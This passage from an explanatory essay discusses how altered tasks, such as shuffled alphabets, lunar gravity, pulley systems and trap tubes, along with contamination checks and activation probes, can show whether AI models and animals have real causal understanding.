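The objection is right about low scores, but testers can address it. They could give every test-taker the same recording of someone else's exploration, which would remove differences in exploration skill. They could also offer the same world as text and as images, and ask comprehension questions about what is on the screen. To estimate how many extra actions discovery takes, the foundation compares the fewest actions needed by someone who already knows the game with people's best first attempts. A tester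 could make the same comparison for a model by letting it replay a game it has solved.

It also helps if the system writes down its model of the environment. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan by running it. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.33% on the 25 public games, and with this method it reached 95.35%. Some of that gain came from using more reasoning to rerun games that had scored below 80 and keeping the better result. A tester can read such a program, change one rule of the game without warning, and count how many moves pass before the model corrects the program. If the model edits only the line that is now wrong, it has located the change, which the tester could not tell from the number of moves alone.

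## When a system fails an altered task, what has failed?

Few test-takers write out their model as a program that a tester can read, so testers usually have to work backwards from wrong answers. Suppose someone has to predict how long a ball takes to fall one metre on the Moon. The right answer is 1.11 seconds, but a wrong answer could have several different causes.

| What went wrong | Possible answer | How a tester could find out |
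|---|---|---|
| The person has only a rule fitted to Earth | 0.45 s | Show one lunar drop, then ask about a lunar pendulum: still wrong |
| The person has the law, with g stuck at Earth's value | 0.45 s | Show one lunar drop, then ask about a lunar pendulum: now right |
| The person thinks lunar gravity is six times stronger | 0.18 s | Ask whether balls fall faster or more slowly there |
| The person forgets to take the square root | 1.23 s | Provide a calculator that applies the formula |
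| The sum is harder than the familiar one for Earth | Anything near 1.11 s | Set an equally hard sum about Earth |
| The person has no reason to answer differently | "Hold your hand out for two seconds" | Make the old answer costly |

Only the fitted rule implies that the person has no model of how gravity affects falling. Someone who uses the right law with an outdated number gives the same answer, and the astronauts who started their catches too early were probably closer to this case. The person who holds out a hand for two seconds hasn't made a mistake, because that is long enough to catch the ball in both places.

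### Competence and performance

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when it has to use that knowledge. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on something. They seem to know something about falling that their poor hand control hides.

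Removing an obstacle can also confirm that the knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, who learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. This result made it more reasonable to conclude that Nim lacked the competence for language.

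Firestone describes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, one of which is to give the machine a human limitation. Tiny changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, while people don't notice the changes. But the classifier reads the exact file, and people see the picture through their eyes. When researchers put a simulated retina in front of classifiers and looked for changes that still fooled them, the altered picture of a cat took on doglike features, and people who saw it briefly also called it a dog.

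Testers can also place a machine's limitation on people. Some classifiers label meaningless patterns "crossword puzzle", but they have to choose from a fixed list. When people had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the classifiers more often than chance would predict. In other cases, the fairest comparison gives people and machines different materials. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy collapses once the patch shrinks past a certain size. Classifiers' accuracy declined gradually on the same patches, but it collapsed in the same way when researchers used patches chosen to suit the classifiers.

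The distinction could excuse any failure, since there is always some limitation to blame. Anyone who claims that a system is more competent than its score suggests should therefore identify the limitation responsible, remove it, and show that the score rises. The main dispute about analogies in language models centered on an attempt to do this.

### One puzzle in two alphabets

If a b c d becomes a b c e, what should i j k l become? Most people answer i j k m, because the last letter moves on by one. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave puzzles like this to 57 students and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-3 did better than the average student, and the researchers concluded that it could solve new analogy problems without having trained on them.

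Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might have trained on similar puzzles, which several websites discuss. They shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order above each puzzle:

x y l k w b f z t n j r q, followed by a h v g m u o p d i c s e

Suppose a letter puzzle uses a reordered alphabet in which n follows t and s follows c. If b f z t becomes b f z n, then p d i c should become p d i s. Different wrong answers suggest different causes of failure.

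| Answer | How someone might reach it |
|---|---|
| p d i s | Moves the last letter on by one in the new alphabet |
| p d i d | Moves it on by one in the usual alphabet |
| p d i e | Moves it on by two in the new alphabet |
| p d i n | Copies the new last letter from the example |

Hodel and West also used a gap of two letters instead of one in some puzzles. With both the wider gap and the new alphabet, GPT-3 got less than 10% right on four of the six kinds of puzzle, while 121 students were about as accurate as on the ordinary ones. The wider gap alone also lowered GPT-3's scores on most kinds, so the new alphabet wasn't responsible for the whole drop.

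GPT-3 still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting letters into order. Hodel and West take this as a sign that it could process the new alphabet, but removing a repeated letter doesn't require an alphabet. Their comprehension check was also lenient. It required GPT-3 to keep only 30% of its original accuracy on puzzles with a single, smaller change, and GPT-3 fell short on one kind.

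Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, altered the alphabet by different amounts. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and tested about 260 people and three models. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about equally well in every alphabet, but the models' scores fell sharply. The models could mostly follow the new order, since GPT-4 always named the next letter correctly and almost always the previous one.

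The hardest puzzles combined the basic change with three complications, such as reversed order or extra letters in between. People solved only 26% of these and GPT-4 solved 20%, and neither did much worse when the alphabet changed. Scores that start this low have little room to fall, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 was as robust as people.

### Was it only counting?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that the shuffled puzzles require a skill that has little to do with analogy. To see how far n is from t, a model has to count their positions in the list, and language models were then bad at counting. The researchers therefore tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs. It solved 70 of 120 puzzles, about as many as people did.

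In the journal version of their paper, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) included a control. GPT-4 got 21.7% right when it couldn't run code and 22.5% when it could but was told not to, so the improvement came from running code. Thinking step by step helped less. They also asked GPT-4 directly how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet. It was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the distance was never more than two places.

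Even the version with code got nine of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence by a letter two places further on, because it treated the gap as one instead of measuring it. In the tenth, it used code to find the gap and got the answer right. It did about equally well in a second shuffled alphabet that Webb and colleagues invented for the purpose, so it hadn't simply memorised Hodel and West's puzzles.

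Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They say that solving the puzzle above requires understanding what "next" means in the new alphabet, not knowing that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. The designers of these puzzles had deliberately excluded arithmetic.

To solve one of these problems, a system has to recognise the relation in the example (n comes one place after t) and then apply it to another letter (s comes one place after c). Lewis and Mitchell's comprehension check shows that GPT-4 could apply "next", while Webb and colleagues' question about distances shows that it often couldn't recognise the relation. However, the two teams used different versions of GPT-4 and different alphabets. Whether failing to recognise the relation counts as a failure of analogy depends on whether recognising it is part of making an analogy. It surely is for neighbouring letters,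 but for wider gaps it is more plausible that counting is a separate skill.

Besides helping GPT-4 count, running code converted the letters into their positions, which made the puzzle a familiar one again: if 6 7 8 9 becomes 6 7 8 10, what should 21 22 23 24 become? Webb and colleagues accept this, and reply that people also solve unfamiliar problems by turning them into familiar ones. GPT-4 deserves credit for using this method without being told to. But because the method avoided reasoning within the strange alphabet, the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could do so.

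Counting also poorly explains another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They tested GPT-4 and people on three-by-three grids of digits that follow a rule, with one digit missing. When they moved the gap from the bottom right corner to a random position, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions, and finding the missing digit doesn't require counting through a list. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's score or people's. GPT-4 evidently had some general ability to complete patterns, but it depended on the missing piece coming last, as it does when a language model continues a text.

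Webb and colleagues still argue that GPT-4 failed the shuffled puzzles because of a specific difficulty with counting, though they accept that models may rely on retrieving familiar material in other kinds of reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell argue that the models have some capacity for abstraction but are less robust than people. Hodel and West make the more basic objection that whether a system does better or worse than people can't settle whether it reasons, since children do worse than adults and still reason.

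### The same puzzles in 2026

The models in that dispute are now several generations old, although *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) still relies on their results as evidence that people are better at analogy. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models Webb and colleagues' shuffled puzzles, using 600 puzzles for each gap. For comparison, the table includes the 2024 result for GPT-4 with code, which comes from only 60 puzzles for each gap.

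| Model | Gap of one | Gap of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with code | 67% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

People had scored 51.5% with a gap of two. Long and colleagues don't mention letting the models run code, so language models can apparently now solve these puzzles very reliably without it. This doesn't explain why GPT-4 failed. Long and colleagues also used the one alphabet whose puzzles have been public for years, so the newer models may have trained on some of them. But exposure alone clearly isn't enough, because GLM-5.3 did so badly.

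Some of the remaining failures may be valid answers under a different rule. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the next string is h r q a j. If the rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, the answer is j r q a h. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues counted such answers as wrong, but noted that 23 of the 50 errors by GPT-4 with code followed another valid rule. Accepting those 23 would bring its total to 93 correct answers out of 120.

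The effect is largest for puzzles that require replacing an out-of-place letter. GPT-4 with code scored zero out of ten on these puzzles with a gap of two, but all ten answers followed a valid rule. On the same kind of puzzle in Long and colleagues' test, which accepted only the intended answer, Qwen3.8-27B scored 3% and GLM-5.3 scored 7%. These two models may have been unable to repair a sequence, or they may have preferred a simpler rule.

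### A trap that couldn't catch anything

Animal researchers had faced the same problem with the trap tube. Food lies in a horizontal tube with a hole, or trap, in the middle of its floor. The animal has to push the food out with a stick, and loses any food it pushes over the trap. Only three of the nine chimpanzees in two early studies did better than chance.

An animal can succeed without understanding the trap, because when the trap is in the middle, pushing from the end farther from the food always works. James Reaux and Daniel Povinelli tested whether Megan, a chimpanzee that had succeeded, was following this rule. They turned the tube over, so that the trap was above the food and harmless. Megan still pushed from the far end in 39 of 40 trials. An earlier experiment with a capuchin monkey had given a similar result. Reaux and Povinelli concluded that Megan didn't understand how the trap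 worked.

In 2005, psychologists at the University of Redlands in California gave the task to ten students, with chocolates as the food. The students avoided the working trap whenever they could, so they understood it. But when the trap was harmless and the chocolate lay nearer one end, they pushed from the far end in 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had. They also did so in 16 of 20 trials with a tube that had no trap. When the chocolate was in the middle, they used both ends about equally.

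The students probably pushed from the far end because the chocolate then had less distance to travel, a sensible habit that has no drawback when the trap is harmless. An animal that follows a rule and one that understands traps would therefore both be expected to behave as Megan did, so her behaviour couldn't show which she was.

The students also avoided harmless holes in a related task, in which they could pull food towards them with either of two rakes. One side of the table had a hole, but it was out of the food's path. About 80% of the 19 students chose the side without a hole, and most said it was safer. The original researchers had expected anyone who understood gravity to be indifferent. A cat that the Redlands psychologists also tested chose both sides equally when the hole was harmless, so by that standard it would have understood gravity better than the students.

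None of this shows that Megan understood the trap. A better test moves the trap to one side and places the food so that the far-end rule pushes it into the hole. The capuchin succeeded in only 20% of these trials, which is good evidence that it was following the rule. Two chimpanzees made only one and three mistakes, mostly early on. They may have understood the trap, but *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* points out that they may have used another rule, such as always pushing food away from the trap.

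### Two traps instead of one

Later researchers put two traps in the same tube, one that works and one that looks equivalent but doesn't work. *Inhibitory Control, but Not Prolonged Object-Related Experience Appears to Affect Physical Problem-Solving* describes a version for pet dogs. The food starts in the middle, and the dog tilts the tube by pulling down one end. Because the food is equally far from both ends, the habit that misled testers before no longer favours either side. A dog that avoids everything resembling a trap has no basis for choosing a side, and it loses the food if it chooses wrongly.

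Each dog had 50 trials. A dog that guessed would get 25 right on average, and a dog would need at least 33 right to differ significantly from chance (two-sided p < 0.05). Fifty trials give a dog time to learn to associate one trap with losing the food, so a dog that succeeded would need a further test with new kinds of trap. The title also names a possible auxiliary skill, inhibitory control, which is the ability to hold back an impulse. A dog could know which trap works and still pull too soon.

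Primates may have a different difficulty with the original tube. Mulcahy and Call suggest in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task* that apes find it particularly hard to push food away from themselves, which may have hidden what they knew. When they gave ten apes a wider tube, which let the apes choose how to move the food with the stick, the apes did better. In some experiments with such changes, animals also stopped avoiding the harmless trap. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes a redesigned test for parrots that avoids tools and transparent materials. The birds push a container of food along one of two lanes on a table.

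*Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* lists people's failure on such controls among the reasons for replacing the trap tube with other tests. Povinelli doubts that new tasks will help. Povinelli and Henley (2020) argue that researchers assume a new task is similar enough to an animal's experience to make sense to it, but different enough to require abstract reasoning. They think nobody has a principled way to find that level of similarity. This is a serious objection to inferring abstract reasoning from success, but it is less of a problem for interpreting failure, because researchers can check separately whether the animal makes sense of the task.

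### Controls that make a failure informative

A comprehension check has to cover everything the change adds. Wu and colleagues checked comprehension of base 9 by asking what number comes next, and Lewis and Mitchell checked comprehension of shuffled alphabets by asking what letter comes next. Neither question would have revealed that GPT-4 couldn't judge the distance between two letters. A thorough tester would also ask about distances, and test any supporting skill without requiring an analogy.

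The two versions of a task should be equally hard apart from their familiarity. One way to estimate this is to give both to people and subtract any change in their score from the change in the model's:

D = (M₁ − M₂) − (P₁ − P₂),

where M is the model's score, P is people's score, 1 is the usual version and 2 is the altered one. For the grids with a moved gap, GPT-4's extra drop was

D = (81.0 − 47.7) − (71.5 − 77.1) = 38.9 percentage points.

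For the grids with symbols, it was only 0.7 points. This calculation assumes that whatever makes a task harder for people makes it harder for the model to the same extent, which won't be true if the model lacks an auxiliary skill that people take for granted.

Testers also have to choose the human comparison group carefully. Hodel and West's students did well on shuffled puzzles with a gap of two, but Webb and colleagues' online participants got only about half of them right. A model that scored 60% would look worse than people in one study and better in the other. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability. The Redlands students show why testers need actual human results.

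The old response must fail on the altered task, as it does in a tube with two traps. Shuffling the alphabet ensures this for most puzzles, because anyone who keeps using the usual order gets a wrong answer. Removing a repeated letter doesn't, because the old method still works.

The number of items depends on the size of the drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a proportion p to a proportion q, at the usual 5% level of significance, a tester needs roughly

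n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

independent items in each version. A fall from 90% to 80% requires about 200. Lewis and Mitchell also tested GPT-4 on analogies between stories, and rewording the right answers lowered its score from 31 out of 36 to 26 out of 36. With only 18 stories, each presented in two orders, they couldn't tell whether that drop was real. Repeated trials with one animal don't solve this problem either, because Megan's 40 trials say little about other chimpanzees.

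Averages can also hide a systematic error. GPT-4 did better than people on the original stories, with 86% right compared with 78%. But it got all 18 right when the correct answer came first and only 13 when it came second, while people did equally well in both orders. To compare errors item by item, a tester can use Cohen's kappa,

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e),

where o is the share of items on which two test-takers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected if their errors were unrelated. If both get 80% right, e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Observed agreement of 0.84 would give a kappa of 0.5, which suggests that they find many of the same items hard. Agreement of 0.68 would give zero, despite their identical scores.

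Firestone gives an example of a failure that remains under most of these controls. Researchers trained nine image classifiers to judge relations between shapes. The classifiers easily learned to tell whether two shapes were touching or whether one enclosed the other, but they stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. The researchers had ruled out a lack of visual detail as the cause. A restricted list of labels couldn't explain the failure either, since people and classifiers had the same two options. The classifiers' success with the other relations also shows that they could handle pictures and answers of this kind. It was therefore reasonable to conclude that these classifiers, trained in this way, had not learned what "same" means.

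## When does passing an altered task show little?

Success on an altered task is evidence of a causal model only if a system without that model would probably have failed. Such a system can succeed in several ways. The capuchin monkey in the trap-tube experiments, for example, could keep its food out of the hole by always pushing from the end farther from the food, without understanding what the hole did.

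### The answer may already be in print

On Earth, hot gas rises from a candle flame and draws in fresh air from below, which stretches the flame into a teardrop. In orbit the hot gas doesn't rise, so the flame is small, round and mostly blue. Spilled water gathers into floating balls. A language model can repeat all this without working anything out, because textbooks and astronauts have described it many times. Even the question about playing tennis in microgravity has been in print since 2017. A better question would be which way the flame would point if the station fired its engines. (It would stretch in the direction of the acceleration, because the denser cool air lags behind and pushes the hot gas forward.) Fewer texts describe that case, though a tester can't be sure that none do.

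Wu and colleagues chose uncommon conditions but didn't try to guarantee that the models had never seen them. They note that the web probably contains code for drawing rotated versions of some of their objects. If so, GPT-4 might have done even worse under completely new conditions.

Published tests can also end up in the training data of later models. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish that data. They looked for semantic duplicates, training items worded differently from a test question but similar enough that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. At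 least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, were in the training data word for word, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. None of the standard methods for filtering out test questions removed more than 6.5% of the semantic duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its score rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half. When duplicates made up a more realistic 4 in every 10,000 training items, the score on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Scores on related tests mostly didn't rise. A model can therefore improve on new questions from a familiar test without gaining the general ability the test is meant to measure. The researchers found no copies of MuSR in Olmo's original data, so this experiment measures how much contamination could raise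 the score. It doesn't suggest that Olmo's published MuSR scores are inflated.

The evidence is more circumstantial for tests designed to be unfamiliar. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) points out that GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems with changed names and numbers, was public before Claude Haiku 4.5's training data cutoff. The model may have trained on it, but nobody outside Anthropic can check.

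*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger clue. The early ARC-AGI puzzles consist of small grids, and their designers wanted puzzles that no test-taker could prepare for. A language model receives each grid as numbers. The prompt mentioned neither colours nor ARC, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 "green" and 6 "magenta" in its reasoning, which matches the colour code of the published puzzles. The model had evidently trained on material about these puzzles. That material may not have included the private test questions, and Chollet and colleagues can't tell how much it helped.

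A tester can sometimes detect memorised items by giving a model the beginning of one and checking whether it reproduces the rest. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) did this with the first 40% of well-known riddles, and models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost word for word. The nine models averaged 84.9% on these riddles but 50.7% on riddle-like questions that call for a literal answer. Models that recalled more riddles also solved more of them, though stronger models might be better at both. This check can't detect semantic duplicates, because training on a reworded copy wouldn't lead a model to reproduce the original wording.

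### Undoing the change

A system can also pass by turning the altered task back into the familiar one, as when a model changes "headphones" back to "dogs" in the logic task from Wu and colleagues. A model that has memorised the original problem can recall its conclusion and put "headphones" into it, without reasoning about a world in which headphones are the cutest creatures.

Base 9 problems can also be solved by translation. To add 27 and 35 in base 9, one can convert them to 25 and 32 in base 10, add them to get 57, and convert that back to 63. This takes knowledge of base 9, because each conversion depends on what the digits mean there. Swapping a word back requires no knowledge of the new condition, so it deserves much less credit.

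Lunar gravity is an intermediate case because a system can get some answers right, but not all, by rescaling the answers for Earth. A fall from a given height takes √(9.81/1.62) = 2.46 times as long on the Moon, so a system could work out every time on Earth and multiply it by 2.46. This gives the right time for a one-metre drop (1.11 seconds) and for the swing of a one-metre pendulum (4.94 seconds). But a weight on a spring that bounces once a second on Earth also bounces once a second on the Moon, and this method gives 2.46 seconds. A tester who suspects that a system is converting answers from the original task should therefore include a question whose answer stays the same after the change.

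Models do look for such translations. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that the two models repeatedly explained unfamiliar games by comparing them with known ones, such as Tetris and Sokoban. The comparisons were wrong and didn't help, but the same habit would have let the models pass a game that really was Tetris with new colours.

### Counting pulleys

A rule of thumb can also still work after a change that doesn't affect what the rule relies on. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested this with pulley systems. A system's mechanical advantage is the distance one pulls the rope divided by the distance the weight rises. With a mechanical advantage of 3, one needs a third of the force but must pull three times as far.

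A standard block and tackle with three pulleys has a mechanical advantage of 3, so counting pulleys gives the right answer. If the rope then passes around a fourth pulley fixed to the wall, only the direction of the pull changes, so the mechanical advantage is still 3 and counting pulleys gives the wrong answer, 4.

In their first experiment, Robertson and Wolff gave four language models from 2023 and 2024 the code for 810 diagrams of pulley systems with mechanical advantages from 1 to 5. The researchers varied the ceiling height, rope thickness and pulley size, none of which affects the mechanical advantage, and added pulleys that only redirected the rope. The models gave the right number 23.1% to 26.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five values. Their estimates depended most strongly on the number of pulleys. After the researchers controlled for this and the diagrams'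 other features, only GPT-4o tended to give higher estimates when the true mechanical advantage was higher.

In the second experiment, the models compared each of 30 working systems with a jumble of the same parts and chose which had the greater mechanical advantage. They picked the working system 80.7% of the time. In the third, the parts of the nonworking system were properly connected but arranged so that they transferred no force to the weight. The two models still available averaged 50.8%, about the same as guessing. Neither was consistent, since getting a pair right in one order didn't make a model more likely to get it right when the two diagrams swapped sides.

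| Change | Right response | Pulley-counting rule | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher ceiling or thicker rope | Same estimate | Passes | No significant change |
| Extra pulley that only redirects the rope | Same estimate | Fails by raising the estimate | Estimates rose with the pulley count |
| Jumble with the same number of pulleys | Choose the working system | Can't choose | 80.7% right |
| Connected system that transfers no force | Choose the working system | Can't choose | 50.8% right |

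A tester who had varied only the ceiling and the rope would have found that the models correctly ignored irrelevant details, which looks like understanding. Pulley-counting can't explain the result with the jumbles, so the models must have used something else there. The third experiment suggests that they relied on a fairly crude sign of disorder rather than an analysis of how the rope carries force. GPT-4 explained one correct choice by saying that the working system had more pulleys, although both had three.

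### Spiders that used the light

Sometimes the tester removes the information a system normally relies on, and the system finds a substitute. *Spiders in space* (Zschokke, Countryman and Cushing, 2020) describes two young golden silk orb-weavers that spent about two months on the International Space Station in 2011, while two others lived in identical boxes on the ground. On Earth, this species builds its web with the hub near the top and waits there facing downwards, probably because spiders run faster downhill. If gravity guides this behaviour, the hub should be near the middle in orbit and the spiders should face in random directions.

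The researchers measured a web's asymmetry as

(upper − lower) / (upper + lower),

where "upper" and "lower" are the distances from the hub to the top and bottom of the sticky spiral. A symmetric web scores 0. One web on the ground scored −0.83, which means that the part below the hub was almost 11 times as long as the part above it. Two webs from orbit scored −0.23 and −0.53.

The webs in orbit varied partly because each box had lamps along one side, which were on for 12 hours and off for 12. On the ground this side was the top, so Zschokke and colleagues also called it the top in orbit.

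| | Lights on | Lights off |
|---|---|---|
| Webs begun in orbit | Some about as asymmetric as on Earth | All fairly symmetric |
| Resting direction in orbit | Typically 15° from straight "down" | No preferred direction |
| Webs begun on Earth | All asymmetric | All asymmetric |
| Resting direction on Earth | Almost always down | Almost always down |

Without gravity, the spiders evidently used light to tell which way was up. Photographs taken only with the lamps on would have shown some normal-looking webs and nearly normal posture, and might have led someone to conclude that the spiders have a sense of direction that doesn't depend on their surroundings. The dark periods rule this out, although the evidence about resting direction in the dark comes from a single spider, because only one box in orbit had infrared lamps for photography.

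Light was also an incomplete substitute for gravity. Three people who didn't know where each web came from scored the regularity of its threads out of 8. The webs from orbit averaged 2.8, and those from the ground averaged 5.6. It is unclear what the spiders would do if the two cues conflicted, but putting the lamps under the web on Earth could test this.

### A table big enough for any test

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds sensible typed conversations by looking everything up. There are only finitely many possible typed conversations up to a given length, and programmers store all those in which the machine's side makes sense. After each message from a judge, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints its next line. Block thought this machine had no more intelligence than a toaster.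 He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it.

The same argument applies to any finite set of altered tasks, because a lookup table can include an entry for a question about the Moon as it can for any other question. The theorem about agents that cope with every change doesn't rule out a table either, since an observer could recover the causal model from the table's answers.

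The usual reply is that nobody could build Block's machine. If a speaker has ten sensible choices for each word, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible conversations of a hundred words, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Tables for physics also grow quickly. The million-entry table of falling times would need 10¹⁸ entries to also cover a thousand values each for the ball's mass, width and starting speed and the air's density, whereas the equation of motion with air resistance fits on one line.

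Block accepted that the machine might be physically impossible. He replied that he was arguing against a definition of intelligence in terms of behaviour alone, and that one conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition. That is a good answer for a philosopher of mind, but a tester deals with systems that exist and can reasonably ignore a table larger than the universe.

However, the reply about size supports part of Block's position, because it relies on a fact about the inside of the system. On this reply, the same answers are evidence of understanding when they come from a small system but not when they come from an enormous table. Given a limit on storage, a long series of passes supports the conclusion that the system is compact compared with the number of cases it handles. But a compact system may still lack a causal model that includes gravity. The rule fitted to falls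 on Earth is compact and has no such model.

The argument from size also depends on nobody knowing the questions in advance. A table of only a thousand entries would cover a published test with a thousand questions, and even a small language model could store a table of that size.

### Making an undeserved pass less likely

One remedy is to draw new questions at random from a very large family just before the test. If a table of stored answers covers a share f of the family, its chance of getting n random questions right is fⁿ. A table that covers 90% has about a 1% chance of getting all of 44 questions right. This method detects stored answers well, but it is less good at detecting a system that has learned tricks specific to the family, as Olmo 3 seems to have done when it improved on the unseen half of MuSR.

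*GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) automates the writing of new questions by having language models rewrite school mathematics problems so that, for example, a spreading plague becomes a spreading rumour. The numbers and the answer stay the same, so the tester doesn't have to work out new answers. But a model that recognises the original problem can still give its memorised answer, so a pass is less informative than a fall in score. Changing the numbers as well removes this weakness.

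New questions also need checking. The language model that wrote the ambiguous clauses in *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* had instructions to avoid ambiguity.

Combining changes can expose a system that has a separate trick for each. Ten possible changes give 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all, far too many to prepare for one by one. Rewriting the story lowered GPT-5's score by 2.6 percentage points, and changing the names and numbers lowered it by 1.3. Making both changes lowered it by 7.6, almost twice the sum. But Singh and colleagues had discarded many of the rewritten questions that three older models all answered correctly, so the remaining ones were probably harder as well as newer. A failure on a combination also doesn't reveal which change caused it, so testers should try each change separately too.

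It is more efficient to write down the rival heuristic before the test and choose cases where it would go wrong. Making the ropes thicker doesn't help, because both a pulley-counter and someone who understands pulleys would ignore the change. But when two systems have equal numbers of pulleys and only one works, the pulley-counter has to guess. Each right answer then doubles the odds in favour of understanding over pulley-counting, and ten in a row multiply them by 1,024. This is evidence only against the heuristic the tester thought of. The models did well enough with the jumbled systems to rule out pure pulley-counting, yet they failed when the non-working system looked tidy.

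### Looking inside the system

A tester who could open Block's machine would see the table. Neural networks are harder to read, but researchers can at least check whether they encode a distinction that a causal model would need. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for one such distinction, between improbable and impossible events. Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?*, which accompanied the study's presentation at a conference in April 2026, gives the example of cooling a drink. It is commonplace to do this with ice, improbable with snow, impossible with fire, and nonsensical with yesterday.

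For each pair of categories, Lepori and colleagues fed a model many pairs of sentences that differed in little except their category. They recorded the network's activity at the final full stop, subtracted one sentence's activity from the other's, and averaged the differences:

v̄ = average of (r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ and r₋ are the two lists of activity values. The result is a direction in the network's activity. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's activity lay further along that direction. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, this separated improbable from impossible events with roughly 85% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

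The rival explanation is that the network just represents how unusual a sentence is. Lepori and colleagues tested this by also classifying the sentences by the probability the model gave them, and the directions worked at least as well. The researchers had found the directions using sentences about events that break physical laws, but the directions also worked on sentences about events that are impossible for other reasons, such as a person being born with wings.

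The directions also predicted people's judgments. Only 5% of people thought it was possible to clean a cloud. The prediction based on the directions in Gemma 2, a Google model, was 9%, while the prediction based on sentence probability was 57%. For staying awake for five days, 53% of people said it was possible, and the two predictions were 67% and 63%, respectively.

Michael Lepori, who led the study, says that the models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". That seems fair as a loose description, but a network could sort events into categories without representing the mechanisms that make them possible or impossible. It could classify fire cooling a drink as impossible, for example, without being able to work out what fire would do to the drink. As with the linear probes of the orbit models, researchers may also be reading information that the network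 doesn't use in its answers. Lepori and colleagues do report that they could change what the models wrote by adjusting activity along these directions, but they call this evidence preliminary.

Researchers could combine this method with a perturbation test by describing a world in which fire is cold, then checking whether "someone cooled a drink with fire" moves towards the possible side. "Someone cooked dinner over a fire" should move towards the impossible side, while sentences about snow and ice should stay where they are. A stored list of impossible events wouldn't produce that pattern.
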